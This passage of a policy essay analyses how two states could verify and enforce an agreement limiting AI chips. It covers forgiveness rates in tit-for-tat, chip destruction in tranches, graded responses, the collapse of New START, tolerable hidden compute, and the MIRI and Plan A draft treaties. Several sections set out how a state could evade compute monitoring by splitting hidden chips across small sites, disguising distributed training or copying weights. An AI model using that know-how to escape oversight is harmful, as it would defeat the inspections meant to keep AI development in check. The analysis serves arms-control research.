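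Another mistake may end this pattern, but it is as likely to leave both sides withholding as to restore cooperation. In the long run both cooperate a quarter of the time, both withhold a quarter of the time, and they alternate for the other half. Each state therefore cooperates only half the time and gets an average of

$$\frac{R+S+T+P}{4}=\frac{3+0+5+1}{4}=2.25$$

instead of 3. Rarer mistakes delay this result but do not change it. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit-for-tat performs drastically worse with even the smallest amount of error.

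The figure of one-half assumes that each side also overlooks some real breaches, and so sometimes cooperates by mistake. If all the mistakes are false alarms, the result is worse, because a second false alarm during the alternation leaves both sides withholding, and no later false alarm can end this.

### How much to forgive

Molander's remedy is to cooperate occasionally even after an apparent breach. Let *g* be the chance that State A forgives one. If State B cheats once and then returns to honesty, it gains 2 straight away. State A retaliates with probability 1 − *g*, which costs State B 3. The single breach does not pay as long as 3(1 − *g*) is at least 2, so *g* can be no more than one-third. If State B cheats every time, it gets 5 whenever State A forgives and 1 otherwise. This averages no more than 3 if *g* is at most one-half. State A has to respect both limits, so the most it can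 safely forgive is

$$g=\min\left\{1-\frac{T-R}{R-S},\;\frac{R-P}{T-P}\right\}=\min\left\{\frac13,\;\frac12\right\}=\frac13.$$

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found the same rate in 1992 by simulating populations in which successful strategies multiply. If both states forgive a third of the time, a false alarm leads to two retaliations on average before cooperation resumes. If each side makes a mistake 1% of the time, they cooperate in about 97% of rounds, compared with 50% under strict tit-for-tat.

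People seem to respond similarly. In the experiments in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, occasional errors reduced cooperation when a partner followed strict tit-for-tat, but a more generous partner could overcome this effect. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, a statistical analysis of computer tournaments, also finds that players should be more generous when there is noise, but less generous when a match may end at any moment, which could be the case in a race for AI.

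The rate of one-third also depends on patient governments and reliable detection. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, the limit on forgiveness falls to about 26%, because the retaliation comes a period later than the gain. If State A notices fewer than two-thirds of State B's breaches, even retaliating against every one it sees will not deter the occasional breach. Poor verification therefore gives State A more false alarms to forgive, while reducing how often it can forgive and still deter State B.

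A government is unlikely to forgive a rival at random, but it could get much the same effect by limiting how long it retaliates. For instance, it could withhold chips for one round and then supply them again unless inspectors had found something new. Promising to overlook every first offence is riskier. Under "tit for two tats", which retaliates only after two breaches in a row, State B could cheat every other month and average 4, more than it would get by being honest.

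### Bargaining with poor information

George Downs and David Rocke studied a harder version of the problem in *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (1990). They considered rivals that try to restrain each other through their own weapons decisions, often without a treaty. Each side has poor information about what the other has done and why, so a response meant as proportionate may look like a new provocation.

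This kind of bargaining would be difficult with chips. If State A can estimate State B's total only to within 5%, its margin of error is about 210,000 chips. State B might cancel an order for 100,000 as a gesture of goodwill, see no response and conclude that State A was not interested, when State A had not noticed. State A also has to ignore apparent increases smaller than its margin of error, or it will often retaliate for increases that never happened. But State B can then add some chips without provoking a response.

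In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one side make its gestures too clear to miss by announcing a small concession in advance, carrying it out on schedule, and inviting the other side to respond with a concession of its own choosing. It would continue making concessions for a while even without a response, but would always keep enough weapons to defend itself. If the other side responded, the next concessions could be larger.

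State A could announce, for example, that it would destroy 50,000 H100-equivalents on the first day of each of the next three months, and invite State B's inspectors to watch. If State B did nothing, State A would have lost 1.5% of its stock. State B might still dismiss the offer as a disposal of old chips, as critics did with the bombers in 1964, so State A would do better to include some new chips. Osgood's method could also help two states stop retaliating against each other, since one of them has to cooperate first without waiting for the other.

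### Dividing the exchange into tranches

Suppose the invented states agree to destroy 3 million chips each. If State A destroyed all of its chips first and State B then refused, State A's lead would fall from 5.8 million to 2.8 million. If they instead destroyed the chips in ten tranches of 300,000, State A could stop after the first broken promise and still lead by 5.5 million. The two states could take turns going first so that neither always bore the risk.

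This limit on the loss holds only if inspectors finish checking one tranche before the next begins. If the exchange takes three months, a tranche is due every nine days. If inspectors took three weeks to discover that State B's first tranche was full of broken chips, State A might already have destroyed three tranches, or 900,000 chips. The states would have to speed up the tests or slow down the exchange, and a slower exchange would leave more time for secret production.

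As in Deng and Conitzer's games, the last tranche needs separate protection. If State A expects State B to cheat on the tenth and last tranche, it has less reason to honour the ninth, and the same reasoning can undermine the whole exchange. The agreement could require each side to leave a deposit of, say, 400,000 working chips under seal in a third country until inspectors had approved all ten tranches. A state that cheated on the last tranche would then keep 300,000 chips but lose the 400,000 it had deposited. Both sides would have to trust the country that held the deposits.

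Tranches give State A time to look for State B's 0.2 million hidden chips before it has given up much of its own stock, but they do not affect the hidden chips themselves. After three tranches, State A would still have 9.1 million chips.

### A graded response

War on the Rocks describes an AI agreement in which the parties decide beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what consequences follow. The consequences would then be easier to predict and depend less on who was in office when a discrepancy appeared. The table gives an example set of steps for State A, and State B would have the same rights.

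| Step | When State A takes it | What State A does | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | A count or record does not match | Asks State B in private for an explanation | 7 days |
| Inspection | The answer does not settle the matter | Visits the site or tests the chips | 14 days |
| Withheld tranche | State B refuses the visit, or inspectors confirm a shortfall | Puts its next 300,000 chips under seal instead of destroying them | 9 days |
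| Suspension | State B does not make up the shortfall before the next tranche is due | Stops the exchange and resumes buying chips, but keeps talking and allows inspections | 60 days |
| Withdrawal | The suspension fails, or inspectors find a covert project in operation | Leaves the agreement | Permanent |

State B's gain stops growing at the third step, when State A stops destroying chips. This happens at most three weeks after the query, so if each period is a month, the steps use up less than one of the six periods in the earlier calculation. If State A could respond only by withdrawing after 90 days, waiting would use up three periods.

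State A can take the early steps on weak evidence, because neither side loses much if it queries ten discrepancies and nine turn out to be clerical errors. Withholding a tranche is also easy to reverse, since the chips still exist and State A can destroy them later. But State A should be able to skip steps, because a state with a secret data centre would use a week's notice to empty it.

The size of the response is harder to decide. If inspectors find 50,000 chips missing, withholding 50,000 restores the balance but doesn't deter much, because State B loses nothing by trying again. State A might therefore withhold the full 300,000. A larger penalty makes up for breaches that nobody detects, but it makes a false alarm more damaging and State B more likely to retaliate. The query and the inspection are partly meant to reduce that risk by making false alarms rare before either side gives up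 anything important.

### The breakdown of New START

The last years of New START show how rivals used a graded response. The treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Both sides stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. They were still discussing how to resume them when the United States announced an inspection in August 2022 and Russia refused to allow it (Bugos 2023, *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*). In November, Russia called off a meeting of the treaty's consultative commission, which was meant to handle such disputes. In February 2023, President Putin suspended Russia's participation, although the treaty had no provision for this.

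Each government accused the other of breaking the rules. Russia said it could not confirm that the United States had properly converted 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 bombers to non-nuclear use, and that Western sanctions kept its inspectors from travelling. The United States disputed both claims. The commission could not settle the argument because Russia would not meet.

The United States responded in steps, according to the State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023). On 30 March it withheld its half-yearly data on nuclear forces, after confirming that Russia would not send its own. By 1 June it had also stopped notifying Russia of changes to U.S. missiles and launchers, revoked Russian inspectors' visas and decided to withhold data from missile test flights. It told Russia about these measures in advance and offered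 to reverse them if Russia returned to compliance. It continued to observe the treaty's limits on weapons, and Russia said it would do the same.

This was close to tit-for-tat, and it did not bring Russia back. In June an American official said that Moscow had refused to change course, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*. The American measures probably did Russia too little harm. Putin wanted the United States to end its support for Ukraine, and the loss of some data about American missiles was minor by comparison. The United States had even published part of the withheld data in May, in the interest of stability.

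The response was more successful at preventing a spiral. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the U.S. State Department expressed high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024, but said that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number at times. If inspections had been taking place, American inspectors could have counted the warheads on up to ten missiles a year. The department acknowledged that inspections and data would not have removed all uncertainty, but without them it could not say whether Russia had complied.

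In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year, without verification. President Trump called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, then promised to respect the limits only as long as the United States did. This is tit-for-tat with no agreed way to check the other side's moves. In *The Aftermath*, the Federation of American Scientists expects both governments to plan for the worst as a result. It estimates that the two arsenals could nearly double if both countries loaded every warhead they could, though it considers this highly unlikely.

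Nearly eight months passed between Russia's refusal of the inspection and the first American countermeasure. The same delay would be much more serious with chips, because a stock growing 2.5-fold a year would increase by about 80% in that time. But a chip exchange would also give the two sides something more valuable than data to withhold, as long as several tranches remained.

No set of steps can protect an agreement from a dispute about something else. China broke off nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions, and it could do the same during a chip exchange. On 19 November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

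### When there may be no next round

The threat of retaliation deters cheating only if retaliation would still matter to the cheating state when it came. If a covert project gave State B a decisive lead in AI, State A could withhold every remaining tranche without effect. War on the Rocks accepts that this is possible. It says that even an agreement to give warning of large training runs is plausible only if neither side expects a small, temporary lead to turn into a lasting monopoly. If a large enough lead would be decisive, the leading state has little reason to take part.

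The earlier model can show how much this matters. Suppose a cheat has a probability *w* of gaining a decisive lead before State A responds, and a winner goes on receiving the cheat's payoff of 5 forever. The threat then deters cheating only if

$$(1-w)\,\delta^{k}\ge\frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

With δ = 0.9, *w* can be as high as 31% if the delay is three periods, but no more than 6% if it is six. But world leadership in AI might be worth much more than an ordinary month of successful cheating. If the winner received 20 in every later period, the limit for a three-period delay would fall to 7%, and a government that thought it had a one-in-ten chance of winning would be willing to take the risk.

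Whether a covert project could have such a chance depends largely on how much compute the other side still has. Before any exchange, State B's hidden chips equal only 2% of State A's stock. After each state has destroyed 3 million chips, State A has 7 million and State B has 1.2 million, including its hidden chips. To win from there, State B would need much better methods, or AI systems that improved their successors so quickly that a small early lead kept growing. After a 90% cut, State A has 1 million chips and State B has 0.6 million, so a decisive lead is much easier to imagine. State A would also have few chips left to help it catch up.

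One argument for moving some chips to monitored sites instead of destroying them is that State A could put them back to work within days of discovering a covert project, which would make its threat to resume the race credible. The same arrangement would make it easier for State B to break out of the agreement. It suits State A better if State A has more chips at the monitored sites and can be sure of getting them back.

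State A could also retaliate outside the agreement, with sanctions, cyberattacks or, as *Plan A* proposes, a threat to destroy compute. It could do this without another round of the exchange, but would still have to discover the project before it succeeds. State B might also doubt that State A would attack a nuclear power over a data centre, particularly on uncertain evidence.

The danger would remain without an agreement. In an open race, State B could pursue a decisive lead with all 4.2 million of its chips, whereas under an agreement it would have to work in secret with far fewer. The objection is therefore a weak argument against limits, though a strong one against relying on retaliation to enforce them. Early in an exchange, when both sides have many chips and neither is close to a decisive lead, tranches and graded responses may be enough. Later, State A has to make sure that State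 B cannot hide enough compute to gain a decisive lead before inspectors find it.

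## Deciding how much hidden compute is tolerable

State A can never be certain that State B has no hidden compute, so it has to decide how much it could accept. American officials faced the same problem with missiles and adopted a standard called effective verification. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), the United States has considered a treaty effectively verifiable if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. A treaty can meet this standard even if some violations are never detected, provided they are too small to matter.

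### The Senate debate on the INF Treaty

The Reagan administration asked for "effective" verification, which it meant as a stricter test than the "adequate" verification earlier administrations had asked for, because it believed that the Soviet Union was breaking existing treaties. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* lists a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia among the most serious Soviet violations. American satellites found it in 1983, but Moscow did not admit until 1989 that the radar violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A six-year delay between finding a covert AI project and settling the matter would almost certainly be too long.

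An administration document at the Reagan Library (1988) lists confidence in the agreement, deterrence, and detection early enough to protect the United States and its allies as the three objectives for verifying the INF Treaty, and does not include finding every missile. Paul Nitze, Reagan's chief arms adviser, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the treaty's safeguards were the most intrusive in arms control history but could not guarantee that no missiles were hidden in the Soviet Union (Belcher, 1988, *INF treaty safeguards unprecedented*). Former CIA director William Colby told the committee that the Soviet Union could hide "a single weapon, or several weapons" but not "an effective military force" (Los Angeles Times, 1988).

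Some critics feared a larger hidden missile force. General Larry Welch, the Air Force chief of staff, replied that the treaty banned test flights and that missiles kept in storage would become "useless" without constant exercise, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Perle Backs Non-Nuclear Cruise Missiles*. This reassurance does not apply to chips, because their owner can test them inside a warehouse and better algorithms let them do more each year.

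The standard still doesn't define what counts as militarily significant. The foreword to Allan Krass's book on verification, written at SIPRI, notes that governments argue about this internally, and that people who disagree about verification often really disagree about whether they want arms control at all. Officials can call for a lower or higher tolerance depending on whether they dislike or like a chip agreement. State A should therefore decide how it will set the tolerance before it sees the latest estimate of State B's hidden stock.

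### How long a hidden stock needs for a large run

One way to put a number on military significance is to choose a training run that would matter and calculate how long the hidden chips would need to complete it. Take a run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of the largest known runs of 2025. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip and 40% utilisation, State B's 200,000 hidden H100-equivalents would need

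$$\frac{5\times10^{26}}{200{,}000\times10^{15}\times0.4}=6.25\times10^{6}\ \text{seconds}\approx72\ \text{days}.$$

State A would have to find the chips, choose a response and carry it out within those 72 days. With 2,000 hidden chips, State B would need almost 20 years, so State A could probably ignore a stock of that size if this were the only run it feared.

In the earlier search example, investigators had a 5% chance each year of finding any one site of 10,000 chips, and therefore a 64% chance each year of finding at least one of State B's 20 sites. Their chance of finding one during the 72-day run was only 18%.

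State B could not change the chance of discovery by using fewer sites of the same size. With ten sites, investigators would have half as many to find, but the run would take twice as long. Either way, the run would take about four site-years, and the chance of discovery would be 18% if the risk at each site stayed constant. For a 90% chance of discovery before the run ended, investigators would need a 44% chance each year of finding any given site, and a higher chance than that to leave time for a response.

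### Whether 16 chips is too strict a limit

Researchers at MIRI have proposed a far lower limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would require any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s to be kept at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft agreement would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs above 10²² FLOP.

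One reader of the proposal objected that this was too strict. At 50% utilisation, 16 chips would need

$$\frac{5\times10^{26}}{16\times10^{15}\times0.5}=6.25\times10^{10}\ \text{seconds}\approx1{,}980\ \text{years}$$

to complete a run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Since runs of that size had not yet caused a catastrophe, the reader suggested a limit that would put one about 50 years away. Allowing for a tenfold improvement in algorithms, that gives 64 chips.

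The limit looks even stricter when memory is considered. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, but training a trillion-weight model by the usual methods takes roughly 16 bytes per weight, or 16 terabytes. The owner could keep most of this data on slower storage, but the run would then take even longer.

MIRI wants to prevent much smaller runs. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers, which doubles an H100's speed. Sixteen chips would then reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years, while 64 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in six months. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the ceiling is so low. Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a dangerous model, which MIRI compares to driving through fog towards a cliff. MIRI also expected an agreement to take one or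 two years to come into force, by which time a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a better model.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about what size of training run to prevent. The reader's starting point is 500 times as large as MIRI's, on the grounds that existing models have proved safe enough. That is reasonable evidence about runs of 5×10²⁶ FLOP with 2025's algorithms, but weak evidence about runs of the same size with later algorithms. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they will use up the tenfold allowance in about two years.

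A more awkward objection is that inspectors could not enforce the limit. Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor groups of 16 chips.

A legal limit can be much lower than the tolerance, which is the largest hidden stock that State A can accept missing. The INF Treaty's legal limit was zero missiles, though its supporters accepted that the Soviet Union might hide a few. A limit of 16 chips would let inspectors treat an undeclared group of 500 as a breach without proving that it was dangerous. State A would still need a separate figure, probably much higher, for the size of hidden stock it had to find in time.

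The limit also applies to each group rather than to a country's total, so State B could keep its 200,000 hidden chips in 12,500 groups of 16. Scher and colleagues try to prevent this by counting chips as one group if they work together or have fast enough links, and by asking governments to watch chip sales. Inspectors would then have to detect cooperation between groups, which is harder than counting chips in a room.

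### How better algorithms erode a fixed limit

Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples each year. After three years, the same chips can do 27 times as much:

$$200{,}000\times3^{3}=5.4\ \text{million}.$$

Even if State B smuggled in no more chips, its hidden chips could then do as much as 5.4 million could at the start, which is more than its whole declared stock. If efficiency rose sixfold a year, they could do the work of 43 million, over four times State A's declared stock.

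The limit of 16 also looks less strict as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the run that would have taken 1,980 years would take about eight years if started five years later, and 11 months if started seven years later. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, the run would take three months if started five years later. These figures assume that the gains apply equally to large and small groups of chips.

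The threefold figure is rounded from an estimate that Ho and colleagues published in 2024. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, or a yearly gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times. MIRI says that more recent data point to much faster progress. In late 2025 Aaron Scher published a rough analysis with a headline gain of 60 times a year for matching a capability that another model already has. Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, partly because a developer can train on the leading model's answers, but it might be all that a covert project needs to do.

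Other evidence suggests that small projects benefit less from algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested important innovations at small scale and could account for only a small part of the historical gain. Most of the rest came from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the run, particularly the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If so, a group of 16 chips would gain much less than threefold a year, and the limit of 16 would last longer than in the simple calculation. State B's 200,000 chips are enough for a very large run, so State B would get far more of the benefit.

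Progress can also come in sudden jumps, which an average rate obscures. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute required by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at the threefold rate. A similar discovery could make a tolerance obsolete before the body that sets it meets again. A different approach to AI might need far less compute than current methods, in which case a limit on chips would offer little protection.

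A covert project would make slower progress on its own because researchers need chips to test new algorithms. A member of the AI Futures Project gives this as the reason the covert project in *Plan A* moves slowly. That project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the rest of the world uses roughly 100 million for AI research. If research speed rose with the square root of compute, the covert project would work at about 7% of the world's speed. In a year when the rest of the world tripled its algorithmic efficiency, the project's own discoveries would raise its efficiency by only 8%. The square root is only an assumption, but the project would be much slower under most plausible relationships between compute and research speed.

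This helps State A only if outside discoveries don't reach State B's hidden project. Algorithms spread through published papers, leaked code and researchers who change jobs. If State B learns about every advance immediately, it gets the full threefold gain without running any experiments.

### What copying changes

Stolen or published weights would let State B skip training. A one-terabyte model fits in the memory of 16 H100s, with about 0.28 terabytes left for processing requests. A group of chips at MIRI's limit could therefore run a frontier model, even though it is far too small to train one. State B's hidden chips could run 12,500 copies, each handling many requests at once.

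Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using models whose weights are already public. They would instead limit post-training (further training of a finished model) to 10²³ FLOP. State B's hidden chips could reach that amount in 21 minutes. On MIRI's assumptions, 16 chips would need about ten weeks. The limit might restrain ordinary companies, whose chips inspectors can see, but it would hardly slow a covert project the size of State B's.

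For copied models, the number of hidden chips State A could tolerate would depend on how many copies would be dangerous. If State A fears that 10,000 automated researchers could quickly design a better model, State B would need around 160,000 chips to run them, so a tolerance well below that would make sense. If one copy could help somebody make a biological weapon, even the 16 chips needed to run it would be too many. In that case, guarding the weights would do more good than lowering the limit on chips.

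### Training across many small sites

Distributed training, which spreads one run across several sites, weakens limits on the size of each site. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that sites of about 5,000 chips might together carry out a large run, and that a state breaking an agreement would have good reason to do this. State B could divide its hidden stock among 40 such sites. Partly because of this risk, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to looking for buildings.

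The main obstacle is again the time needed to exchange corrections after every step. Suppose several groups of 16 H100s train a model with 10 billion weights, and each group processes a million words or word fragments per step. Each step's arithmetic takes about 9 seconds. The corrections fill 20 gigabytes and take 160 seconds to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, so the chips would be idle about 95% of the time. If the groups exchanged corrections only once every 100 steps, the chips would be busy about 85% of the time.

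Recent experiments show that training can work this way, at least for models well below the frontier. In January 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind described Streaming DiLoCo, which trained models with billions of weights to similar quality with about a hundredth of the bandwidth. That May, the start-up Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-weight model that it had post-trained on computers in many places. Covenant-72B followed in March 2026. Its developers trained its 72 billion weights over the ordinary internet on about 1.1 trillion words and word fragments. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per word or fragment, the run took about 5×10²³ FLOP, which is half of MIRI's ceiling but a thousandth of the 5×10²⁶ FLOP used above.

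None of these projects was trying to hide. A covert version would have to disguise regular, heavy traffic between its sites, and would probably become less efficient as it added sites. As with any split, State B gains only if the smaller sites are hard enough to find. A site of 5,000 chips would have to be less than half as likely to be found as one of 10,000, which may well be the case if it can pass for an ordinary office or workshop.

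A cap of 50,000 chips per site would therefore do little to constrain a state that could link its sites well. State A would have to decide how many hidden chips it would tolerate across all of State B's sites, including those too small to attract attention individually.

### Adding chips while holding back algorithms

To address the spread of algorithms, the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* would restrict software while letting compute grow. Most improvement in AI would come from larger training runs at monitored sites. Governments would steer companies away from algorithms that would help a covert project and towards advances that are hard to copy, such as methods that work only at very large scale.

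Verification is easier when AI progress comes from more compute rather than better algorithms. If State A's monitored stock grew a hundredfold and algorithms did not improve, State B's unchanged hidden stock would fall from 2% to 0.02% of State A's. If algorithms improved a hundredfold instead and every advance leaked, the hidden stock would still equal 2% but could do a hundred times as much. Larger runs may also be safer because developers can get more capability from models that reason in readable text, without using designs whose reasoning people cannot follow.

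Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, objects in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that the added chips would be dangerous if the agreement failed. In *Plan A*, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about five times as fast. Davidson therefore calculates that an explosion would be 25 times as fast in 2033 as in 2030, and about 600 times as fast in 2040. One that would have taken a year with 2030's compute could take two weeks in 2033 and perhaps a day or less in 2040.

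The cheating state could also start using every algorithm that the agreement had banned from use but allowed researchers to publish. Davidson worries that each government might break the agreement first because it feared the other was about to.

A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* disputes the speed because some steps take a fixed amount of time. A week-long test takes a week however many chips are available. If a tenth of the year's work could not go any faster, speeding up the rest 25-fold would shorten the year to 50 days, and speeding it up 600-fold would shorten it to 37. Davidson's shortest times therefore look doubtful, though even 37 days would leave inspectors and governments little time to act.

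*Plan A* relies on a threat to prevent this. The United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also need regular permission from the other side to keep running. Davidson doubts that either government would find a violation quickly enough, and doubts even more that it would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China would have to destroy American data centres knowing that it would lose its own. By then, the United States might have copied its new model elsewhere. China would also have to destroy chip factories and much of the new robotic industry to prevent a quick recovery.

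Davidson suggests starting with the opposite policy of adding no compute and improving software slowly. If that proved unsafe, governments could still add chips later, but giving up enormous data centres already in use would be very hard. He accepts that software would leak to covert projects more easily than chips would. Better security would help, as would designing algorithms for special hardware that covert projects lack. A member of the AI Futures Project agrees that limiting compute might be easier to enforce than *Plan A*.

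If monitored compute grew and software improved little, State A could tolerate a larger hidden stock, but it would need to be able to stop State B within days if State B seized its own monitored chips. If compute stayed fixed and software improved, a sudden breakout would be less dangerous, but State A would have to tolerate fewer and fewer hidden chips. Davidson's order is safer if State A doubts that it would destroy a rival's data centres within days, provided that State A can keep new algorithms reasonably secret.

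### Setting a tolerance and revising it

State A can begin with the smallest training run that would threaten it. Let *W* be the size of that run in FLOP, using the algorithms available when the agreement starts. Let *T* be the number of seconds State A needs to find the chips and complete its response. If algorithms improve by a factor of *g* each year, the largest tolerable hidden stock after *y* years is

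$$h=\frac{W}{10^{15}\times0.4\times T\times g^{y}}.$$

For a run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP, this gives the following numbers of H100-equivalents.

| Time to find the chips and respond | At the start | After three years, threefold yearly gain | After three years, sixfold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 161,000 | 6,000 | 740 |
| One year | 40,000 | 1,500 | 180 |
| Three years | 13,000 | 490 | 60 |

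State B's 200,000 hidden chips exceed every figure in the table. If State A needed a year to find and stop a covert project, it could initially tolerate 40,000 hidden chips, one-fifth of what State B has hidden. The later figures are also well below the number of chips that satellites could reliably find. The calculation ignores improvements during the run, so State A should use the value of *y* for the end of the period it is planning for.

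The choice of *W* matters more than anything else in the formula. With MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, the initial tolerance for a one-year delay falls from 40,000 chips to about 80. If monitored sites could lawfully run 5×10²⁸ FLOP, State A might decide that only a secret run of similar size would put State B ahead. The tolerance would then be 4 million chips.

The two figures reflect different fears. Scher and colleagues argue that risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, because a superintelligent system could be catastrophic whatever anyone else had. A government that mainly fears falling behind its rival cares more about the size of the hidden stock relative to its own. If State A took both dangers seriously, it could calculate both figures and use the lower one. It should also calculate separately for copied models, since the formula covers only training.

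State A must then compare its tolerance with a cautious upper estimate of State B's hidden stock, because a median estimate would be too low half the time. If the estimate is above the tolerance, State A can make a smaller cut, spend more on finding hidden sites or prepare a faster response. Keeping more of its own chips addresses only the fear of falling behind. If none of these measures brings the hidden stock within tolerance, the agreement fails the test of effective verification, though State A might still prefer it to an unrestricted race.

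A yearly review would probably be too slow. At a threefold yearly gain, the tolerance falls by 42% in six months, and at sixfold by 59%. The two governments could review the tolerance every six months, and also after the theft of a leading model, a large improvement in algorithms or a successful distributed run at a new scale.

They would also need a rule for disagreements. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their proposed technical body tighten some limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Either government could therefore block a permanent reduction. To avoid this, the two could write a schedule of reductions into the agreement and relax it only if both consented. They could agree to slow the schedule if the measured gain from algorithms was smaller than expected.

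## Judging the full draft agreements

Two groups have drafted complete agreements between the United States and China. Scher and colleagues published MIRI's draft in November 2025, and the AI Futures Project published *Plan A* in July 2026. Under both, the two governments would find almost all the world's AI chips, move them to sites that inspectors can watch, and control how the chips are used there. Neither draft would require anyone to destroy chips at the start. They differ mainly in what happens afterwards. MIRI's draft would stop AI progress until somebody knows how to continue safely, while *Plan A* would let it continue at an agreed pace.

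### MIRI's draft agreement

The MIRI draft would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than some well-known models required. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that much and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times, so their developers could not lawfully train them again. People could keep using existing models.

Better algorithms might let a training run below the limit produce a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes the agreement harder to verify or that leads towards superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Inspectors would enforce this ban mainly through interviews and whistleblowers. The ban is probably the weakest part of the design, because a few researchers can work out an algorithm on paper and test it on a handful of chips.

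Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, compulsory reports, power use, challenge inspections and tips. Owners would then keep the chips at declared sites, where inspectors could install cameras and sensors, slow the connections between chips, or rerun declared jobs. If inspectors still could not rule out forbidden work, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off.

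This rule is cautious, but an honest company could lose the use of a data centre just because the inspectors' methods were not good enough. The treaty text also allows inspectors to treat sites differently if the sites are sensitive for national security. Governments would insist on this, but a state would be most likely to put a covert project at such a site.

An international technical body would run the inspections, and the United States and China would keep their own means of checking each other. An Executive Council, with the two countries as its first members, would oversee the technical body. If a smaller country broke the rules, the coalition could impose sanctions and visa bans, cut off its chip supplies and, if necessary, disrupt its AI project. These measures would be much less useful against either of the two leading countries. A council of two could hardly vote to punish one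 of its own members, so if China or the United States broke the rules, the other would have to retaliate.

The draft has no planned end date. Scher and colleagues want the ban to last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which they think could take decades. They also want nearly every country to join. They estimate that an American pause would give the nearest Chinese company about six months to catch up, and that a pause by both countries would probably give the next competitor a couple of years. They would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure in return for joining, and pressure those that refused.

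To enforce the ban on large runs, inspectors need to establish that each side has very few hidden chips, though they do not need an exact count of its total. State B's 200,000 hidden chips could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three and a half hours. Scher and colleagues believe their proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but accept that new methods could weaken it. Its success therefore depends heavily on the research ban, which has to keep hidden chips from becoming more useful for as long as the agreement lasts.

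### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out Plan A in a scenario by six authors, including Ryan Greenblatt, who separately proposed that each country destroy a percentage of its chips. According to *Executive summary*, a blog post on the scenario, each government would first declare its compute, and the whole world would stop training new models while the two countries negotiated. Training would then resume under common rules. Both countries would raise a ceiling on what AI systems may do, at the same time and by the same amount.

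Astral Codex Ten describes faster training in the early 2030s, then a halt in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts. Those systems would spend roughly the next ten years working on how to make more capable ones safe.

The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips. Factories could sell only to licensed customers, inspectors from both sides would watch production, and owners would need permission to resell. Existing chips would move to licensed data centres, called "whitesites", which the other side's auditors could visit. Equipment there would record how the chips were used. Astral Codex Ten says engineers would need one or two years to get this equipment ready, so auditors could count chips well before they could reliably check their use.

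The plan relies on the estimate that investigators could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The number left untraced depends on whether that percentage refers to China's chips or the world's. Astral Codex Ten applies it to China's stock, but the AI Futures Project's estimate for a covert project is a share of the world's compute. In April 2026, China had about 2 million H100-equivalents and the world had about 20 million. A hidden 1.5% would therefore be 30,000 chips if it were a share of China's stock, or 300,000 if it were a share of the world's, which is 15% of China's total.

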